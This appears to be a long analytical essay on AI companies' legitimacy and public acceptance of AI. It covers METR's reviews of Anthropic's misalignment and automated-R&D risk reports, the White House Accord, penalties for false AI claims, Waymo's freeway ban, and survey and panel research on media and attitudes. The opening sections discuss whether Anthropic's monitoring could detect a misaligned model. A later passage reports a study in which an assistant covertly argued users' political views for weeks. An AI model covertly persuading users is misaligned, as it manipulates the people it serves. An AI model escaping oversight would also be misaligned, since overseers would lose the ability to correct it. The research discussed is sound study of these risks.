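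In October, the evaluation group METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

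The reason for judging a model safe matters because it determines how long the judgment will hold. If a model is safe because it can't do much damage, a more capable successor may not be, whereas good safeguards might also protect against the successor. A headline reporting that outside experts agree with Anthropic would therefore be accurate but give the company more credit than METR did. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes both the agreement and the criticism in a heading: "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low."

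The terms of a review also affect its value as an endorsement. Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions. But their review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal risk report.

METR had much wider access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative,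 though not their main conclusions. Greater access therefore gave METR better grounds for its judgement but left readers less able to check it.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that METR is too close to Anthropic, is too small and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. These are good reasons for caution, though a captured reviewer would be unlikely to have published October's criticisms. In May, METR (2026) had also found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can tell the public that an argument is weak but can't stop Anthropic from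 releasing the model.

### The White House Accord

A government has that authority, or can obtain it, so its approval matters in a different way. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the occasion, the vice president praised working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

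The ceremony let officials appear to be in charge of a powerful industry without passing a law, and it let the companies make a public promise with the president's backing. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg spoke at the White House about the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date.

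These dates make the promise easier to check, because in January a reporter can ask each of the six companies for its auditor's name. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors may also start a month before minimum standards exist, and the companies they examine will have hired them. An auditor would add real legitimacy by publishing an unfavourable finding that forced a company to change something. Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering whether to give the agreement legal force, which would make such a change more likely.

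### When AI writes the pitch

Many start-ups have to win over their first investors with a slide deck. Nyilasy's Ghost Framing Theory, published in March 2026, concerns founders who use generative AI to write the case for their own companies. The "ghost" is the AI, a ghostwriter whose role the audience may never discover. Nyilasy argues that AI helps founders because it can produce text quickly and continuously, combine many documents, write in any tone and draw on a vast body of human writing.

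Investors use AI as well, to screen the pitches they receive. Nyilasy therefore predicts different results for different pairings.

| | Investor reads unaided | Investor screens with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Founder uses AI | Better reception than without it | Better still |
| Founder writes alone | The baseline | More likely to be screened out |

These predictions compare ventures of equal quality at the first stage. Nyilasy expects the investor's use of AI to matter less as the two sides get to know each other.

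Nyilasy calls the theory a first step and collected no data to test its propositions. The article cites a commercial study in which 250 investors and 250 business owners compared pitch decks, and 80 per cent of them found those written by GPT-4 more convincing than those written by people. But half of these judges weren't investors, and saying that one would invest is much easier than investing. In the article's opening example, a coffee entrepreneur wrote a competition entry with ChatGPT, said so openly and won, which fits poorly with the idea of a ghost.

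The effect predicted by the first proposition may also weaken as more founders use AI. If polished writing impresses investors because it seems to reflect a capable founder, it should impress them less once every founder can produce it. Nyilasy recognises this possibility but doesn't build it into the prediction. Researchers could test it by writing up the same ventures with and without AI, assigning the versions at random to investors who do or don't screen with AI, and repeating the experiment a year later. They would also need to include agents that conduct the exchange with little human help. Nyilasy set these aside as "science fiction", but that description was already out of date by the end of 2026.

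### Penalties for false AI claims

Several bodies can act when a persuasive pitch is false. The mildest are the advertising industry's own reviewers. In April 2025 the National Advertising Division, which had earlier questioned Google's Gemini video, recommended that Apple change or drop the claim that its Apple Intelligence features were "available now", because some weren't. The division can't fine companies, but it can refer those that ignore it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency.

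The FTC imposed a stronger sanction on DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In its 2024 complaint, the FTC said that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service's work was as good as a human lawyer's. The company settled, and the FTC's final order in February 2025 required it to pay $193,000, notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and stop claiming that its service performed like a real lawyer unless it had evidence.

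Lawyers had objected to DoNotPay before the FTC did, and for a different reason. In January 2023 its founder, Joshua Browder, planned to have an AI system feed arguments through an earpiece to a defendant in traffic court. He dropped the plan after state bar officials, by his account, warned him that he could go to jail. The FTC was concerned with whether the product did what customers had paid for, while the bar's objection was about who may practise law and would have applied however well the product worked.

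Securities regulators act against false claims about AI to protect investors. In March 2024 two American investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about their use of AI. The following year, prosecutors and the Securities and Exchange Commission charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed the purchases, when workers in the Philippines were doing it by hand. Investors who thought the company could grow without hiring people had more reason to complain than shoppers who received their orders.

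These claims are specific enough to be proven false, so regulators can pursue them. But the penalties can be small compared with what a company stands to gain, so the publicity may hurt the company more than the fine.

### Waymo and the closed freeway

A company can also lose permission when its published safety figures look very good. The driverless taxi company Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, as Fortune (November 2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

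Waymo says nobody crashed or got hurt, so the incidents don't count against the 82 per cent figure, which measures only harm that has happened. California also had to consider road workers who had good reason to expect no traffic where they were standing, and police officers who need drivers to stop when told. Cars running the same software may all repeat a mistake, such as driving around a patrol car, that would otherwise be limited to one driver.

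There is a reasonable case against California's ban on driverless freeway trips. If passengers switch to human drivers, and those drivers crash more often on freeways, the ban may have prevented a frightening kind of incident but led to more injuries. Settling this would require crash rates for freeways alone, since an average over all roads may not apply there. California also withdrew only part of its permission. A week later, Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, although the company itself had paused driverless freeway trips nationwide.

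### One act, several audiences

Waymo's passengers, the highway patrol and the state judged the same cars by different standards. A company can try to satisfy each audience in turn, but it can't always stop one from seeing what it does for another. Anthropic said it redacted METR's evidence to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. Its investors would want that information protected, but the redactions left the public with less evidence for checking METR's conclusion. The White House Accord may likewise reassure shareholders who fear regulation and annoy voters who were hoping for it.

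In April 2025, Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, announced in a memo that the company would be "AI-first" and would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI could do. An investor could read this as a plan to cut costs, but many users read it as contempt for the people who had made their lessons, and some posted that they were deleting the app. Von Ahn later said he hadn't given enough context. In August he partly blamed his remarks for growth in daily users at the low end of what the company had expected, though that growth was still about 40 per cent in a year.

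## Whether media exposure changes acceptance

Duolingo's memo angered many users, but use of the app kept growing. Researchers studying whether media exposure changes acceptance therefore have to choose what to measure, such as people's opinions of a technology or their use of it.

| Measure | A possible question | Why a "yes" may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Have you heard of ChatGPT? | People also hear about things they detest |
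| Trial | Have you ever tried it? | One try may have put the person off |
| Regular use | Do you use it every week? | An employer may insist on it |
| Trust | Would you rely on its answers? | The person may trust the product but not the company |
| Approval | Will it make society better? | The person may have no use for it |
| Support for regulation | Should the law restrict it? | Enthusiasts may want rules too |

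### Use and approval in 2026

More than a billion people use AI, but many Americans expect little good from it. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a study by Gallup and two partners in which 28 per cent of US employees used AI at least weekly. *AI at Work* (Groundwork Collaborative, 2026), an advocacy group's survey with the polling firm Ipsos, found almost the same share, three in ten. In that survey, 51 per cent of workers thought AI at work would only or mostly benefit owners and executives, 6 per cent thought most or all of the benefits would go to workers, and two thirds expected AI to make work worse.

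These figures don't prove that people use AI while disliking it, because the 30 per cent who use it weekly could all belong to the third of workers who don't expect it to make work worse. A 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, gives firmer evidence. It found that 66 per cent used AI regularly but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it, so at least 20 per cent used it regularly without being willing to trust it. About 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation, so many regular users must have thought so too.

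Polls of the general mood about AI are also gloomy in the United States. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October index that combines responses to six statements about AI. Among more than 7,300 adults, the index was 42 out of 100, which is on the negative side. They expected AI to make the economy grow but not to create jobs. In late 2025 Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans, of whom 15 per cent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

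When the Pew Research Center polled 25 countries in spring 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Wiblin that Americans have a "dual sentiment" about AI. They are willing to use it for daily chores but worry about its effect on society.

### AI in the midterm elections

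This worry reached American politics in November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres.

Analysts disagree about how much this mattered to voters. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), the law firm WilmerHale calls AI a newly prominent issue and expects it to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also says that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while pro-safety groups did well, and that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though any bill would still need President Trump's signature.

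Both readings could be right, since politicians may act on an issue that worries many voters even if it decides few votes. The campaign groups' results are weaker evidence because groups choose which candidates to support. In a year when Democrats did so well, a group that backed more of them would have a good record whatever voters thought about AI.

Someone might get free recipes from a chatbot and still vote against a data centre because it might raise her electricity bill. Election results can't show how many voters did both. Pollsters would have to ask the same people about their votes and their use of AI.

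### Expectations and knowledge

For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked mostly the same questions of US adults and staff at Anthropic, which published the report. Among staff who responded, 91 per cent expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now, so ignorance of today's systems is unlikely to explain the gap.

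According to Park's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the 10,980 adults belonged to an online panel that people join by choice. Between 12 and 21 per cent of them answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out of the percentages. With those answers included, only about 31 to 34 per cent of the adults, rather than 39, expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The 1,334 staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question. When the polling firm asked another 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting such a discovery had risen from 39 to 44 per cent, the largest change on any question. News about AI may have caused the rise, but two separate samples can't show whether it did.

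Staff also reported larger time savings from their own use of AI. Among staff, 59 per cent said that a task took a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26 per cent of US adults who use AI at work. Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ more in their experience of AI than in how they think the labour market works. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. Their explanation is plausible, but people who expect a great deal from AI are also more likely to join an AI company, and they may gain financially if it succeeds.

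The link with unemployment also shows why high expectations don't necessarily mean approval. An employee who expects both a great discovery and mass job losses may be hopeful about the discovery but dread the job losses.

People who feel well informed don't always expect faster progress either. In Sweden, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) found that people who rated their own knowledge of AI more highly tended to predict a slightly later date for uncontrollable superintelligence. However, self-ratings are a poor test of knowledge, and a Nobel-level discovery is much less extreme than superintelligence. Although mathematics has no Nobel Prize, the AI-written proofs of November and December 2026, which came after the Anthropic surveys, make the staff's expectation look better founded.

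Expectations can become more accurate when people soon find out whether they were right. *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares American firms' forecasts of their own AI use with their actual use between 2023 and 2026. At first the firms adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected rate. A firm can check such a forecast within months, but members of the public who read that a discovery is due by 2030 will have to wait longer to find out whether it was right.

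### Why users are more favourable

*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports a survey of public sector workers in several countries. Of those who used generative AI, 75 per cent were optimistic about AI in their field, compared with under 40 per cent of those who didn't. Using AI may have made them optimistic, or optimists may have been quicker to try it. The survey questioned people only once, so its results can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

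Adjusting for age, education and politics doesn't solve the problem, because two people who match on all three can still differ in how much they liked gadgets to begin with. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) makes these adjustments to data from August 2024 and still finds a coefficient of 0.539 in favour of users, meaning that their odds of giving a more positive answer about AI's impact were about 1.7 times those of non-users (exp(0.539) ≈ 1.71).

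People who read a lot about AI may like it more because of what they read, or they may read about it because they already like it. To help separate these explanations, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly or randomly assign what they see.

### A Dutch panel during ChatGPT's first year

In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) questioned the same people repeatedly to find out whether ChatGPT was setting off a moral panic. In a moral panic, debate is intense and mostly negative, and people treat a threat as larger than it is. Scholars have usually blamed the news media for such panics but have seldom examined what individual readers think.

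The researchers recruited 2,216 Dutch adults from an online panel for the first of five survey waves, which asked how many days a week they used each of the country's main newspapers and news sites. In the four later waves, from January to October 2023, participants said whether they had heard of ChatGPT. Those who had heard of it also rated, from 1 to 7, how large its effect on society would be and whether it would make society worse or better. After dropouts and quality checks, 1,212 people remained in the second wave and 750 in the fifth. One check removed people who claimed to have forgotten that ChatGPT existed, since they may have discovered that this answer let them skip questions.

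Dubèl and colleagues also collected 2,056 articles that mentioned ChatGPT from 17 print and online outlets. Software found the sentences that named ChatGPT, translated them into English and labelled each one positive, neutral or negative towards it. The software's labels agreed well with a person's on 100 sentences (0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). An article's tone was its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones.

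There was no existing measure of how large an impact an article predicted, so the researchers used two substitutes: how far its tone was from neutral, and whether its sentences contained more strong words or weak ones. Both are crude, because an article that calmly predicted the end of half of all office jobs might be scored as predicting very little impact.

### How the researchers linked readers to articles

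The researchers estimated each person's exposure from the outlets she used and what those outlets had published in the four weeks before each wave:

exposure = ln(sum over outlets of days of use per week × number of ChatGPT articles)

Suppose a woman reads one newspaper five days a week and another on one day. If the first published 20 articles about ChatGPT and the second published 10, her total is 5 × 20 + 1 × 10 = 110. Taking the logarithm, here about 4.7, keeps a few people with very large totals from dominating the results.

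To estimate the tone of the coverage each person saw, the researchers also multiplied each outlet's contribution by its average tone and added the results. If the first newspaper scored +0.1 and the second −0.2, her score would be 5 × 20 × 0.1 − 1 × 10 × 0.2 = 8. Her reading would be slightly favourable overall because she spent most of her time on the more favourable newspaper.

For opinions, the researchers also included each person's answer from the previous wave. In effect, they looked at whether a person's opinion moved further than that of someone who had given the same earlier answer but read different coverage. A lifelong dislike of technology would already show in the earlier answer, so it would not count as an effect of the newspaper. For awareness, the researchers made no such adjustment and looked at which people who had not yet heard of ChatGPT had heard of it by the next wave.

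### More awareness but no change of opinion

| | Jan–Feb 2023 | Mar–Apr | Jul–Aug | Sep–Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of ChatGPT | 56% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Expected effect on society (7 = large) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.11 |
| Worse or better (7 = better) | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

People with more news exposure tended to learn about ChatGPT sooner. Among those who had not heard of it, the model predicts that 54 per cent of people with high exposure (one standard deviation above average) would hear of it by the next wave, compared with 45 per cent of those with low exposure (one standard deviation below). Education had a stronger association. The odds of learning about ChatGPT were about 2.5 times as high for people with higher education as for those with a medium level, while doubling a person's news exposure was associated with about 7 per cent higher odds.

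Exposure had no detectable effect on opinions. One standard deviation more exposure to positive coverage was associated with opinions 0.04 standard deviations more favourable (95 per cent interval about −0.02 to 0.10). For negative coverage, the estimate was −0.01 (interval about −0.09 to 0.07). Coverage that used stronger language, or was further from neutral, had no clear effect on how large an impact people expected.

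The study found no moral panic either. The number of articles rose and then fell, their average tone hardly changed, and the share of negative sentences declined. Dubèl and colleagues report that people came to expect a smaller impact and became slightly more positive. But in the table's averages, expected impact rose between the first two waves and then stayed level, while opinion dipped and recovered. Because the models adjust for the previous answer, an early rise that levels off can appear as a downward trend. The averages are also imperfect, because each wave added people who had only just heard of ChatGPT.

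The researchers suggest that a panic may not have happened yet, because earlier panics were often about children, who probably did not use ChatGPT much in 2023. The later alarm over Meta's chatbots and the 2026 campaigns fit this suggestion, though both were American.

### What the panel could have missed

The largest gap in the analysis is that it does not account for direct use. The survey asked whether people had tried ChatGPT, but the analysis combined those who had with those who had only heard of it. Suppose a man tries the chatbot because of an article, and it writes him an excellent letter. The article has affected his opinion, but only through the product. Another man tries it because his employer provides it, and also reads a business newspaper for his job. The newspaper may not have affected his opinion, but the two would still appear together in the data. Adjusting for use would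 help remove misleading correlations like this one, but it would also remove the article's real effect on the first man.

Another problem is that people choose which outlets they read. The researchers adjusted for education, enthusiasm for technology, and use of television and social media, but readers of a financial daily may differ from other people in ways that no one measured. Their opinions could then change for other reasons, such as what they hear at work. Adjusting for people's earlier answers accounts for existing differences of opinion but not for these later influences.

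The exposure score may also hide a real effect, because it records what people usually read, and a subscriber can skip every article about chatbots. If the correlation between the score and actual reading were only 0.5, a true effect of 0.20 standard deviations, about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale, would appear as roughly 0.10, the top of the interval for positive coverage. The outlets' tone was also fairly stable, so the researchers had few sharp changes to study.

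The articles date from January 2023 onward, and by the second wave more than half of the panel had heard of ChatGPT. The panel is therefore much better evidence about the months after ChatGPT's launch than about the launch itself.

### Experiments with news and hands-on use

Random assignment removes the problem that people choose what they read or use. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that randomly assigned news headlines to 10,800 people. The headlines warned of an AI catastrophe, described AI's immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. People who saw the headlines about catastrophe became more concerned about it but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern for most. News can therefore change a specific worry, at least for the length of a survey. This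 doesn't contradict the Dutch result, because readers may soon forget one headline or see the opposite message elsewhere.

Experiments in which people used AI tools have found little change in their attitudes, but were too imprecise to rule out modest effects. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (2025), participants used different AI tools in online discussions and were asked before and afterwards whether AI can make discussions less polarising. A tool that suggested text or replies produced the largest change, raising agreement by 0.23 points (interval −0.02 to 0.48), so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about twice the estimate.

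In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, two groups of 55 people each had one conversation with a chatbot. Among those who knew they were talking to an AI, the average score for positive attitudes towards AI barely changed (from 3.50 to 3.48). Among those who thought they were talking to a human, it rose from 3.46 to 3.58, but this increase of about a fifth of a standard deviation was not clearly different from chance. Both groups used a chatbot, so the study tested the effect of labelling it as an AI or a human more directly than the effect of using it.

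| Study | What people encountered | Length | Change in attitudes to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubèl and colleagues | Their usual news | Ten months | 0.04 standard deviations for positive coverage, not clearly different from zero |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Assigned headlines | One survey | More concern about catastrophe, no less about immediate harms |
| *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* | Assigned AI tools | One study | At most 0.23 points on one question, not clearly different from zero |
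| *Attitudes towards AI counseling* | One chatbot conversation | One session | Between −0.04 and 0.22 standard deviations on the positive scale |

Longer contact does not guarantee a larger effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an assistant argued with some of its users for eight weeks about universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. It argued for the payment with opponents and against it with supporters, but their political views hardly changed. The researchers also measured trust in the assistant and in AI generally every week. Because they randomised the persuasion rather than access to an assistant, the study can't isolate the effect of two months of ordinary use on trust.

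### Testing a launch

None of these experiments tests a product launch or a company's demonstration, but researchers could adapt the design of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) to do so. Its participants answered questions about AI, read a packet of material like what they might find online, and answered again. Only some packets described AI systems in human terms.

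To study a launch, researchers could show half the participants the company's stream instead of the packets, and the other half an unrelated film of the same length. They could also give half of each group access to the product. Comparing the four groups would show whether the stream changes attitudes without use, whether use changes them without the stream, and whether a good demonstration leads to disappointment once people try the product. A second survey a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

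Such an experiment would need about 1,600 people who saw the stream and 1,600 who didn't to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Fewer would be needed if participants also answered the questions beforehand. The experiment would have to begin before the launch, because after a launch as famous as ChatGPT's, people who had never seen the stream would soon encounter the product in the news, at work or in a relative's post.
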